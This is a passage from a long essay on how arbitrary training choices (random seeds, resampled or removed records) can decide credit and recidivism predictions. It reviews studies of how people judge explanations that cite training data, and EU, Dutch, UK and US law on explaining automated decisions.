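*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proposes two measures of how much models with similar accuracy disagree. Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different prediction from at least one competing model than from the developer's. Discrepancy is the largest share whose predictions would change if the developer switched to a single competing model. In the paper's smallest example, 100 people fall into four equal groups, and no model that adds up weighted facts can be right about more than three of the groups. Four such models each get a different group wrong, so each is 75 per cent accurate. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, and nobody gets the same prediction from all four.

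They then measured both on eight American datasets, most of them about reoffending, and counted a model as competing if its error rate was within one percentage point of the best model's. Depending on the dataset, between 4 and 53 per cent of people could get a conflicting prediction. On data about people scored with COMPAS, ambiguity was 44 per cent and discrepancy 17 per cent. The share of people affected could also differ by race. For rearrest for a violent crime, competing models gave conflicting predictions for 72.9 per cent of African Americans and 37.2 per cent of white people.

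These figures are worst cases. For each person, Marx and colleagues searched for the most accurate model that would reverse her prediction. When they instead fitted 1,100 models in an ordinary way, by varying how strongly training penalised large weights, the COMPAS figures fell to 10 and 7 per cent. So even if some equally good model would have approved an applicant, the lender may have been unlikely to build it.

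When two models disagree about a person, one of them is wrong, so more accurate models have less room to disagree. Marx and colleagues' best COMPAS model misclassified a third of the people. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical decisions, reports that larger models produced fewer conflicting predictions when they were also more accurate.

A newer study of prisoners found less disagreement. Since 2009, prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi to assess the risk that someone will reoffend. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) used records of about 17,500 releases to build 78 possible replacements with similar accuracy, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 agreed about nearly 70 per cent of these people, and two models picked at random agreed about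 a given person 91 per cent of the time. Most disagreements concerned people near the cut-off. Disagreement may have been lower partly because Singh and Castillo accepted only models in which progress in rehabilitation could never raise a prisoner's score and error rates were similar across groups. These requirements rule out many models that Marx and colleagues would have counted.

For about three people in ten, the prediction would still depend on which of the 78 models the prisons chose. The models also weighted the same facts very differently, even when they made the same prediction about a person. An explanation of the model's mechanism can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of model even when the decision doesn't.

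Two models that agree on yes or no may still estimate a person's risk differently, which matters if a lender uses the estimate to set interest rates. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) illustrates this with two models that make the same yes-or-no predictions, though one estimates a person's risk at 9.3 per cent and the other at 40 per cent.

### Slightly different records

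The lender might also have happened to collect slightly different records. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, imitated this by training 101 models for each task, each on a random resample of the same training data. For each person they calculated the chance that two of the models would agree, which they call self-consistency. If *B*₀ of *B* models refuse her and *B*₁ approve her, it is

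1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁ / (*B*(*B* − 1)).

If 80 models refuse her and 21 approve her, her self-consistency is 0.67. It is 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly.

On the COMPAS data, using random forests (models that combine many decision trees), about half the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that at least 19 of the 101 models gave a different decision from the majority. Nearly a quarter were close to 0.5, so a developer who picked one model would in effect have decided their cases at random. On Old Adult, a set of census records used to predict income, most people were above 0.9. The share of people whose decisions are nearly random evidently depends a great deal on the task.

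Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, made a much smaller change: they removed one record and kept the seed fixed. They trained a neural network on a version of the census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. When the training data included a 39-year-old service worker, the network predicted with 87 per cent confidence that a 51-year-old self-employed woman with a degree earned more than that, but when they removed him, it predicted that she didn't. The two had nothing obvious in common. Removing him changed 603 predictions, about 2 per cent of the dataset.

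*Leave-one-out Unfairness* also reports how many people's predictions changed at least once when the researchers removed 100 randomly chosen training records, one at a time. The share was about 7 per cent on a German credit dataset and 10 per cent on the census data. Since they tried only 100 removals, the share of people whose result depends on some single record could be higher. For a network that matched faces, the share was about 77 per cent after only 25 removals, although randomness in how training paired the photographs may have caused some of the changes. With simpler linear models, far fewer predictions changed on every dataset except the faces, and those changes mostly affected people near the cut-off. With the networks, many high-confidence predictions also changed, so a lender can't find the fragile cases just by looking for scores near its cut-off.

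Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, looked for the smallest set of training records whose removal would reverse a given prediction. They used logistic regression on five kinds of text and estimated the effects of removal with influence functions. Their algorithm found such a set for about 80 per cent of film reviews but only about 10 per cent of student essays, and retraining without the set usually reversed the prediction. The sets averaged between 134 and 569 records, depending on the task and how the model represented text, though for many predictions a few tens were enough. In one case, the model misclassified a favourable review of a film about sex, drugs and show tunes, and removing a single hostile review that also mentioned sex and drugs would have corrected the error.

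Yang and colleagues suggest that people could use these sets to contest a decision, for instance by showing that the records were mislabelled or irrelevant. Such a set can exist even for a decision that passes Cooper and colleagues' test. A random resample leaves out any one record about 37 per cent of the time, so the test will usually expose a decision that depends on one person, but a resample will almost never leave out all of 20 particular records.

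### What the lender could truthfully say

If the lender retrains its model many times, with new seeds and slightly different records, and nearly every version refuses an applicant, then the model's objective and data explain much of why she was refused. The same is true of the man with six months in his job, at least when only the seed changes. The refusal could still be wrong, since Cooper and colleagues note that models can agree perfectly and all be mistaken. St George's, for example, would presumably have got the same discriminatory scores every time if it had refitted its program to the same selectors' gradings.

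A refusal may instead stay the same under every seed but change if a few records are removed. With squared error, this is true of the lender's applicant because of C. A general description of the data would mislead her if it left out how few records her refusal depended on.

With absolute error, her refusal depends on the seed, and the lender should say so. It could tell her that its records didn't settle her case, so the decision depended on a random starting point. If it said only that she had too little time in her job, it would describe the calculation correctly but imply that its records of past borrowers supported the refusal. Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers who study a behaviour across many seeds treat the details of any one seed as noise. That is reasonable when studying training in general, but those details alone may determine whether this applicant gets a loan.

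Changing the random seed shouldn't change the decisions of a scorecard based on ordinary logistic regression, although using different records or a different form of model might. The seed can matter for neural networks and random forests. We can learn little about how often it does from the studies of people's outcomes, because Marx and colleagues compared near-best models regardless of how they arose, Cooper and colleagues resampled the data, and Black and Fredrikson fixed the seed in their main experiments. Vary and colleagues separated the effect of chance from that of the choice of data, but they studied an image network and two language models, not decisions about people.

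### Whether an arbitrary refusal wrongs her

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary decision is not in itself morally wrong, except in special circumstances. They are concerned about scale, because if many organisations use the same algorithm, or algorithms based on the same data, a person may be arbitrarily shut out of a broad range of opportunities.

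Suppose ten lenders train models on the three borrowers using absolute error, each with its own random seed. Each model has an even chance of refusing the applicant, so all ten will refuse her only about once in a thousand times. If the lenders all rent the same trained model, the chance that all ten refuse her is one half. Each lender's decision is as arbitrary as before, but a single unlucky seed can now keep her from borrowing from any of them.

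Black and Fredrikson's work suggests in reply that even one arbitrary decision can be unfair if the decision-maker needs a good reason for it. American police, for example, need probable cause to arrest someone. If a face-matching model links a suspect to a crime only because its developer happened to include an unrelated person's photograph in training, part of the evidence for the arrest is due to chance. Creel and Hellman could accept this as one of their special circumstances. The two sides would then disagree only about which decisions require reasons. Whether a private loan decision does depends on what justification a lender owes.

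A lottery can be a fair way to settle close cases, but the seed makes a poor one because the lender draws only once, when it trains the model, and applies the result to everybody until it retrains. All the applicants with two years in their jobs lose together, and any of them who applies again next month with the same details will lose again. The lender also tells them that they lost on merit rather than by chance.

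### Telling her the odds

Marx and colleagues want developers to report multiplicity as routinely as error rates. They think people whose predictions depend on the choice of model should be able to contest those predictions and have a say in which model the organisation uses. They also see multiplicity figures as a safeguard against explanations that make a model look more reasonable than it is.

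For the applicant, the most useful figure would be the share of retrained models that would have approved her. If 46 out of 100 would have, she has a good reason to ask for a review or try another lender. But the lender would have to say what it had changed between runs. Marx and colleagues got an ambiguity of 44 or 10 per cent from the same COMPAS data, depending on how they searched, and a lender that wanted to look decisive could choose the narrower search. The figure would also be rough, because with 100 runs a share near one half has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

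Telling her the odds helps her little unless the lender also changes how it handles cases like hers. The lender could combine many models and use the majority decision, but that gives no reason for the result when the models split almost evenly. With absolute error, the average slope over many runs would be about 0.5 and her score would be about 1, which is the cut-off.

Cooper and colleagues propose that the system make no prediction when self-consistency is low. On Old Adult, models would have been wrong about nearly 40 per cent of the people set aside, compared with 17 per cent overall, so little useful prediction was lost. On COMPAS, however, at their suggested threshold, random forests would have made no prediction for almost half the people. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* similarly recommends passing a case to a human expert when the models don't agree enough.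 A loan officer may be inconsistent too, but she can ask the applicant for facts the model never had.

Singh and Castillo would give each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the competing models assigns. They compare this to resolving doubt in favour of a defendant, and note that it gives the prisoner what a successful objection would have won. In their test, the policy wrongly flagged 28 per cent of the people who did not reoffend, compared with 43 per cent for their ordinary scoring model, but it missed 31 per cent of those who did, compared with 17 per cent. A lender that copied the policy would approve more people who would have repaid and more who would default, so the case for it depends on who should bear the risk when the models disagree.

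Disclosure seems most useful when the odds are near even and someone at the lender can change the result. If 99 out of 100 models refuse an applicant, she gains less from knowing this, although she does learn that bad luck in training is unlikely to explain the refusal.

### Measuring it in systems already in use

None of these studies shows how often chance decides cases in a system that is in use. Even Singh and Castillo, who worked with real prison records, compared models they had built themselves rather than versions of the one the prisons use.

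A lender could find out how often retraining would reverse its decisions by retraining its model, perhaps 100 times with only the random seed changed and 100 times with the seed fixed and the records resampled. It would then run a year's applications through every version, using its actual cut-off, and count the decisions that changed. To do this, it would need to have kept the training data, code and settings. An auditor would also need to know which decisions staff had overruled, because a changed prediction does the applicant no harm if a loan officer would have approved her anyway.

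A lender can count the decisions that change between models without knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid, but it would need to know this to show that the models are equally good. Two models could predict repayment equally well for approved borrowers and disagree mainly about refused applicants. To learn which model was right, the lender would again have to make some trial loans, this time to applicants on whom the models disagree.

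## What people make of explanations that cite training data

Suppose the lender sends its applicant a letter about C, or about all three past borrowers. She may feel fairly treated, understand the decision better, or find a real error in it and get the loan. These don't always go together. A courteous letter might leave her feeling fairly treated even if the reason it gives is invented. If she learns from a curt note that her file lists two years when the true figure is three, she could get the loan. The feeling is the easiest of the three to measure, because researchers only have to ask people about it.

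### Sarah and Claire

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) tested how people judge automated decisions that come with different explanations. They invented the decisions, all of which went against the person concerned. In one, a car insurer uses a model to predict how likely each driver is to have an accident and make a claim. One driver, Sarah, is 35, has driven for 17 years and does a fifth of her driving at night. She doesn't qualify for the cheapest premium.

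In one version, the insurer tells Sarah that it based the decision on thousands of similar cases, and describes a previous customer called Claire. Claire was 38, had driven for 18 years, occasionally broke the speed limit and did a quarter of her driving at night. She had an accident the following year. Binns and colleagues call this a case-based explanation. They compared it with three other styles:

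- **Input influence** lists how much each fact about the person counted for or against her.
- **Sensitivity** gives the change in each fact that would have altered the result.
- **Demographic** gives statistics on the results for people of the same age, sex, income or occupation.

The first two are mechanism-level explanations. The case-based style comes closest to a design-level one, since it cites a training record.

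Participants rated five statements on a five-point scale: that they agreed with the decision, that they understood how it was made, that the factors were appropriate, that the process was fair, and that the person deserved the outcome.

In the first study, 19 people came to a laboratory and thought aloud about 15 cases. Several raised objections that the lender's applicant could raise about C. One said that Jing wouldn't necessarily do badly after a promotion just because Joel had. Another pointed out that nobody knew why John hadn't repaid his loan, and he might have become terminally ill. A third wanted to know how many customers the company had based its decision on. By contrast, a participant approved of a sensitivity explanation that told a man he would have got a £5,000 loan if he had earned £2,000 more or asked for less.

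The second study tested 325 people online, in five groups of 65. Each group saw 12 cases, either all with the same style of explanation or all with none. The style made little difference. It did affect how appropriate people found the factors and, in the loan cases, how fair they found the process, though the loan result was barely statistically significant.

In the third study, 65 people read about someone whom four lenders or four insurers had turned down, each giving a different style of explanation. The style now mattered much more. People consistently rated case-based explanations lower than sensitivity explanations on the fairness of the process and the appropriateness of the factors, and also on whether the person deserved the outcome in the loan cases. They sometimes rated case-based explanations below the other two styles as well.

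Binns and colleagues suggest that people who repeatedly see one style of explanation get used to it and focus on the details of the cases instead. Neither online study quite matches the situation of a refused applicant, who reads one letter about her own case. The third study is closest to the situation of someone who applies to several lenders and compares their replies.

The low ratings are only weak evidence against telling the applicant about influential borrowers. In the case-based style, the insurer picks Claire because she resembles Sarah, so a lender using that method would tell the applicant about B instead of C. Binns and colleagues also wrote the explanations themselves rather than taking them from a working model, so Claire had no influence on any prediction.

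People may also have disliked the case-based style because it made plain that such models learn from other people. One participant complained that the lender should look at the applicant's own ability to repay, "not characteristics of others who couldn't pay back the loan". Every model in the study was supposed to have learned from past customers, but a reader is less likely to think of those customers when shown a list of weights than when shown a story about Claire.

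The experiments also can't show what people gain from a general description of the model's objective and data. All participants in the insurance scenario read that the model predicted accidents and claims using data about thousands of other drivers, so even the group with no explanation had read a short design-level account.

Binns and colleagues measured whether people thought they understood the process, but did not test whether they were right. People can feel they understand and be wrong, as when they confidently explain why a model should associate wolves with snow. Those who felt they understood a decision tended to think it fairer, but not always. Ratings of understanding had a correlation of 0.40 with ratings of a fair process, compared with 0.69 between ratings of a fair process and a deserved outcome.

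### Judging a whole model

An applicant might also want to know whether the model treats people like her unfairly in general. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked more than 160 online workers to judge the fairness of a model that predicts reoffending. They used the same four styles of explanation, but generated them from a working model. Participants regarded some styles as less fair in themselves, while others made them more confident that the model was fair. Which style best exposed an unfairness could also depend on whether it ran through the whole model or affected a particular case.

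This study comes closer than the one by Binns and colleagues to testing whether people can find a real fault. It also suggests that an organisation needs to know what might be wrong with a model before it can choose the best explanation. However, people who lower their rating of a model may still be unable to identify what went wrong in their own case and get someone to correct it.

In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) described a system's training data to potential users, which is close to what the first of the four views recommends. They first investigated which facts about the data people found most compelling, then showed people explanations of this kind for four systems. Their results suggest that such explanations can change how much people trust a system and help them assess its fairness.

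Someone could still reach the wrong conclusion from a good description of the data. A patient who read that the American health score was trained on the records of many Black and White patients might have been reassured, even though the score was flawed because it used cost as the label. To test whether descriptions of training data help people judge fairness correctly, researchers would have to include some models with faults of this kind and see whether people notice them.

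### People who build or use models

People who build or use models are more likely than applicants to work with influential examples. In *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning in fields such as health care, human resources and driverless cars. Six built models and four used them. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts and talked to each for 30 to 60 minutes. None had heard of training-data attribution, but they were mostly receptive to the idea once they heard it described.

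The users put little value on explanations that cite training data. One doctor said they would be curious about a model's training data but called this a luxury, and thought going back and forth with a system to get explanations was quite unrealistic. The same doctor would have liked to see similar past cases to help decide how far to trust a prediction. People who used chatbots at work wanted examples that would help them ask better questions.

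The developers had more use for training examples because they spent much of their time finding and repairing faulty data. They described wrong labels, missing entries, outdated records and dates that software had read as ordinary numbers. But one developer doubted that a single example from a large dataset would be informative, and preferred to know which collection of data was responsible.

*Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024) drew on the same interviews and added a survey of 31 developers. Each developer worked through two imaginary tasks, one with a bird identification app and one with a credit scoring app. A screen showed a case the model had got wrong and training examples relevant to the error. The developers could choose whether the tool selected these examples by the effect of removing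 them, changing their labels, or giving them ten times the weight. They could also choose how the tool measured that effect, and whether to see one example or as many as ten.

The survey found no clear preference for removal, the change researchers usually study, over the other two changes. It also found no clear preference for the model's error over the other measures. The developers chose a change based on what they suspected had gone wrong. Their only statistically significant preference was for seeing ten examples, the largest number offered.

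These answers fit the doubts about telling an applicant only about C, at least when a lender has many records. They don't show how she would react to a list of ten borrowers. The developers knew the model had made an error and only had to find the cause, while an applicant first has to work out whether there was an error. Developers can also inspect and change the training data, which an applicant can't do. The researchers asked which information seemed most useful, but didn't test whether it helped anyone find the true cause of an error.

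### Trust and appeals

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI, according to UCD Smurfit School's 2026 press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. One group read an explanation of how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. The study looked at how participants felt about the decision and what they would do about it.

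Both explanations increased trust. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

This may not be a comparison of the two levels of explanation. An account of how an AI works might cover its training data or only describe its calculations in general terms, and the press release doesn't give the wording. The two groups differed by only 0.13 of a point in their intention to appeal, much less than either differed from the group with no explanation.

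The researchers attribute 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust to a feeling of being respected, so the content of the explanation may have mattered less than the courtesy of giving one. If so, people might also trust a court more after an equally considerate letter that contained nothing about the AI, which would be worth testing in a future experiment.

Other experiments show how much perceptions of fairness depend on more than whether a decision is right. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two experiments in which people regarded human judges as fairer than AI judges, with a narrower gap when the AI's rulings were easier to interpret. Pfeuffer, a psychologist, reports an online experiment with 929 people about AI systems that allocate resources. It varied how much participants learned about the system and whether the result favoured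 them. A favourable result was the strongest single predictor of how fair they thought the system was and how much they trusted it.

Respect is valuable in itself, and people whose cases were decided correctly may be glad to avoid a hopeless appeal. But the Dublin figures don't show whether the explanations helped people whose cases were decided wrongly. Those people may also have become more trusting, and so not challenged the mistake.

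The same fall in appeals can have different effects. Suppose a lender refuses 200 people, 20 of them by mistake, and anyone who appeals against a mistake wins. With no explanation, half of those refused by mistake appeal, and so do half of those refused correctly. One kind of explanatory letter helps people recognise mistakes, while another only makes everybody less inclined to appeal.

| Letter | Appeals | Mistaken refusals reversed | Mistakes left standing |
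|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Helps people recognise mistakes | 80 | 18 | 2 |
| Makes everyone less inclined to appeal | 80 | 8 | 12 |

Both letters reduce appeals by a fifth. A lender that counted only appeals would think them equally good, and a lender that also counted the appeals it lost would prefer the letter that leaves 12 people wrongly refused. Binns and colleagues similarly warned that an explanation might make a decision seem more just by exploiting people's cognitive biases.

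### Testing for successful challenges

The experiments with case-based explanations and descriptions of training data measured how fair or trustworthy people found a decision or a system. Binns and colleagues also measured how well people felt they understood it. No participant in these studies had to get a wrong decision reversed. There is also little evidence from systems in use, at least in the courts. In July 2026, the Nuffield Foundation's review of evaluations, *AI and justice*, reported finding no study of how an AI-assisted process in a UK justice setting affected an individual whose case went through it.

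An experiment could compare the two levels of explanation by planting errors in refusals and counting how many people get them corrected. It would need several kinds of error, because each level should reveal some kinds better than others. The example of the invented lender can provide three.

| Planted error | What the calculation would reveal | What an account of the training would reveal |
|---|---|---|
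| Her form says two years in the job, but she has three | The wrong figure, which she can recognise | Nothing, because it leaves out her years |
| A clerk recorded that C repaid 0, but C repaid 3 | Nothing | C's supposed default, though she can't check it |
| The lender promises to judge applicants on repayment, but its label was the profit on each loan | Nothing, if it gives only the years, slope and score | The wrong label, if the lender states it |

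Each participant would play a loan applicant and receive a file of facts about that applicant, including the true number of years in the job. The researchers would randomly assign each participant a letter that gives only the refusal, or one that adds the calculation, an account of the training, or both. Some accounts of the training could describe the objective and the data as a whole, and others the most influential borrowers. The letters should be about the same length, since Binns and colleagues acknowledge that differences in length and format may have affected their results.

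Only some of the refusals would contain an error. Participants would decide whether to challenge theirs and say what they thought was wrong. They would earn money for a successful challenge and lose a little for a failed one, to reflect the time and effort a real appeal takes. A reviewer who didn't know which letter the participant had read would check each complaint and, if it concerned the training, correct any error and retrain the model. The main results would be the share of mistaken refusals that participants got reversed and the share of sound refusals that they challenged.

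The researchers could also ask participants how fair the decision seemed and test their understanding with questions that have right answers, such as what the score estimates. This would show whether the participants who rated the decision fairest, or who understood most, also found the errors.

The experiment would need about 385 mistaken refusals for each letter to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in successful challenges from 40 to 50 per cent. With 65 per letter, the group size in Binns and colleagues' second study, it could reliably detect only a rise of about 24 percentage points.

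Since applicants can't check C's record, the researchers should repeat the experiment with advisers who can ask to see the training records. If the account of the training helped only the advisers, that would be a reason to give it to them and send applicants the calculation and the adviser's telephone number instead.

A lender could run a version of this with real refusals by adding different explanations at random to the reasons it already gives. To learn how many people had accepted a mistaken refusal, it would have to investigate a random sample of the refusals that nobody challenged, as well as the appeals.

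## What the law requires and what can be disclosed

Some laws entitle a refused applicant to an explanation, and others restrict what the lender's letter may tell her about past borrowers. The laws that entitle her to an explanation usually require a mechanism-level one. When legislators have required a record of the objective and the training data, it has usually been for regulators.

### Ten euros a month

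A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known in the court papers as CK, a €10-a-month contract. It relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rates people's creditworthiness. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic facts about her equal weight. The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

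CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision that a computer makes alone and that significantly affects them. This right applied even though Dun & Bradstreet only supplied the score. As Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, the EU's highest court had ruled in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it.

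In CK's case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. This went further than the limited right to be informed that some legal scholars had found in the GDPR. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach that result. She has to be able to understand the explanation, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. For a credit profile, the Court added, a national court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

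All of this concerns the finished model. The hypothetical lender could probably comply by telling its applicant that it considered her two years in the job, that more years raise the score, and that she needed 2.8 years.

The Viennese court that referred the case had also asked whether applicants must be given "information on the origin of the parameters or input variables". The lender's slope is a parameter that came from past borrowers A, B and C, so a yes could have given applicants a right to information about those borrowers. The Court of Justice answered this question together with several others in general terms, and neither required information about origins nor ruled it out.

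An applicant could still argue that she needs some design-level information to contest the decision effectively, which is the purpose of the right. If the lender had trained its model to predict profit, she could hardly contest that choice without knowing about it, and the label might count as one of the "principles" applied to her data. The argument is much weaker for C's record. The judgment ties the explanation to the use of the applicant's own data and never mentions training.

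### The Dutch draft

The Dutch data protection authority took a broader view of "logic" in draft guidance it published in April 2026. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), a law firm's summary, the authority wants an explanation to cover the algorithm's objective, its procedures, the variables and their weight, and the data used. The objective is design-level information, but a lender could state it without revealing the label. For example, "to assess your application responsibly" would be equally true of a model trained on repayment and one trained on profit.

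"The data used" could mean the applicant's data, the training data or both. An earlier statement by the authority was clearer. Legal AIR's *How much disclosure and accuracy should be given when explaining a model?* reports that the authority thought people should expect to be told where the data come from and how training works. This is close to the first of the four views. Nothing in these accounts suggests that an organisation would have to identify individual training examples.

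Under the draft, organisations must offer everyone a general explanation, usually before the decision, that covers the categories of data and the overall weight of each factor. On request, they must also give a person a specific explanation that covers her own data, the weights in her case, intermediate steps such as scores, and how these connect to the outcome. Because the training objective applies to everyone, it fits most naturally in the general explanation, while the calculation in her case fits in the specific one.

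PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) recounts a Finnish case that the Dutch authority uses to show why explanations matter. A man whose loan application had been rejected automatically asked for an explanation and learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. He had grounds for a complaint without knowing how the model had acquired those rules.

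The authority also rules out asking a language model why it rejected a job applicant. PPC Land reports the authority's reasoning that such a model can't evaluate its own parameters or training. If a model answers that the square root of 9 is 3 and adds that 3 times 3 is 9, it has justified the answer without showing how it produced it.

The authority thinks no existing technique adequately explains decisions made by the most complex models, including large neural networks. Digital Policy Alert's *Netherlands* (2026) concludes that organisations using these models for automated decisions are unlikely to meet their duties under the GDPR. An organisation could describe such a model's objective and training data, but the authority apparently doesn't accept that as a substitute for explaining the decision.

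No final version of the guidance seems to have appeared yet. The consultation on the draft closed on 26 May 2026. In its notice for a CPDP workshop that month, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the authority promised the guidance for later in the year.

Borrowers in the Netherlands may soon have a second way to get the same information. Mondaq's *Implementation Decree CCD II And Consultation On The Commission Rules* describes a draft decree, based on the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, that would let consumers request an explanation of an automated credit assessment and a review of the decision. According to an official Dutch document on the government's publication site, Officiële Bekendmakingen, the right to a "clear and comprehensible explanation" is materially the same as the GDPR right.

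### A right for the applicant and a file for the authorities

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by systems it classes as high-risk a further right to ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Unlike the GDPR right, this one can help a loan applicant when a loan officer read the score and made the decision himself. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

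Article 86 also calls for a mechanism-level explanation, because the role of a system and the main elements of a decision are facts about how the organisation handled the applicant's case. This explanation could be fairly rough. The Act covers design in Annex IV, which lists the technical documentation that the provider of a high-risk system must draw up. The documentation must state "what the system is designed to optimise for" and describe the training data, including where they came from and how the provider selected them. A lender that built its own model and trained it to predict profit would have to record that. But the documentation is for the authorities, and the Act gives the applicant no right to read it.

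Amendments in 2026 postponed much of this. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the main high-risk requirements, in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit assessment. These include the duty to draw up the documentation. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the new date alone doesn't determine when people can rely on it.

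A high-risk system already in use before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Someone refused credit under an existing model before December 2027 may therefore get little from Article 86, whenever that article starts to apply. Lenders and applicants may also disagree about whether routine retraining counts as a significant design change. One new borrower moved the invented lender's threshold from 2.8 years to 4.6.

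### "Length of residence"

American credit law is older than these rules and requires less. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that denies an applicant credit must give her "the specific reasons for the adverse action taken", at least if she asks for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender's statement of reasons to "indicate the principal reason(s)". The lender can't tell her only that she failed to reach the qualifying score.

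The lender could, however, write only "length of employment". The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to name a factor without describing how or why it counted against the applicant. In the commentary's example, the lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. So the applicant would not learn that 2.8 years would have been enough, or why a year counts for so little.

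The commentary also requires the lender to give the real factor, such as the age of the applicant's car in the commentary's example, even if she can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness. This guards against lenders giving a plausible reason instead of the true one, but it leaves applicants to come up with their own explanation of why the factor matters, which is the problem Selbst and Barocas described.

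When a decision depends on several factors, the lender has to work out which were the principal ones, and the commentary allows more than one method. The lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the cut-off, or among all applicants. Suppose a larger scorecard gives her 10 points for her time in the job and 20 for her income. The people who barely passed averaged 15 and 30, and all applicants averaged 18 and 24.

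| Compared with | Shortfall for time in the job | Shortfall for income | Principal reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who barely passed | 5 | 10 | Income |
| All applicants | 8 | 4 | Time in the job |

The model and the applicant are the same in both rows, yet the lender could truthfully send her either of two different letters. Räz's point about contrasts therefore applies even to a plain list of reasons. Neither letter would mention the training data or the label.

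### The model and the person

Lawyers often use a distinction that Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale drew in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) between explanations centred on the model and explanations centred on the person. The first kind gives everyone the same description of the system, including its purpose, training data, tested performance and overall logic. The second starts from one person's record and examines how the model treats that record and similar ones. This division does not match the one between mechanism and design.

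| | Mechanism-level | Design-level |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on the model | How years in the job generally affect the score | The objective and a summary of the past borrowers |
| Centred on the person | What would have changed her score | The training records most relevant to her |

The Court of Justice and American credit law mainly address the lower left-hand cell. The Dutch authority's general explanation covers much of the top row. The second of the four views belongs in the lower right-hand cell, and none of the rules described so far clearly requires it.

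Edwards and Veale thought person-centred explanations were promising, partly because a company can often provide them without revealing how its model works internally. But they doubted that a right to an explanation was the best remedy. They feared a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive information they lack the time or expertise to use. They looked instead to other parts of the GDPR, such as the duty to assess risks before using a system.

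British guidance went further towards explaining how a model was trained. *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020), by the Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, lists six types of explanation. A "rationale explanation" gives the reasons that led to a decision. A separate "data explanation" covers the data used in the decision and the data used to train and test the model, including where they came from. The guidance treats these as different things a person might want to know, so giving one doesn't excuse an organisation from considering the other. It isn't a statutory code, and organisations can choose which types to prioritise.

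The law has changed since 2020. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) describes the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 as more permissive than EU law because it lets organisations rely on their legitimate interests to make automated decisions. In return, they must provide safeguards, such as informing people about the decisions and letting them contest the decisions before a human reviewer. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office has published draft guidance on these provisions. The duty to give "information" is loose enough that either level of explanation could satisfy it, so much depends on whether the regulator keeps the separate data explanation in its newer guidance.

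### Telling the applicant about C

If a lender disclosed more than the law requires and named its influential borrowers, it would conflict with C's rights, because C's default is C's personal data. Since C has the most influence on every score, the lender would be disclosing C's default to everyone it turned down.

Leaving out C's name may not help. If the letter mentions someone who had spent three years in a job and repaid nothing, a colleague may recognise C. Even a letter with no details about C can reveal the default. Suppose the applicant knows that A, B and C had spent one, two and three years in their jobs, but not what they repaid. The lender tells her that she scored 0.71 and would have scored 2.0 without C. She divides both scores by her own two years in her job to get slopes of 5/14 and 1. Each slope is the sum of years times repayment, divided by the sum of squared years. The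 squared years add up to 14 with C and 5 without, so the sum of years times repayment must be 5 in both cases. Since including C doesn't change that sum, she can conclude that C repaid nothing.

This calculation is harder for a real model, which is trained on far more records, but there are other ways to extract information. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021), Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick studied them using membership inference, in which an outsider tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. They showed that even some mechanism-level explanations, those calculated from how steeply the output changes with each input, can leak a significant amount about individual training records.

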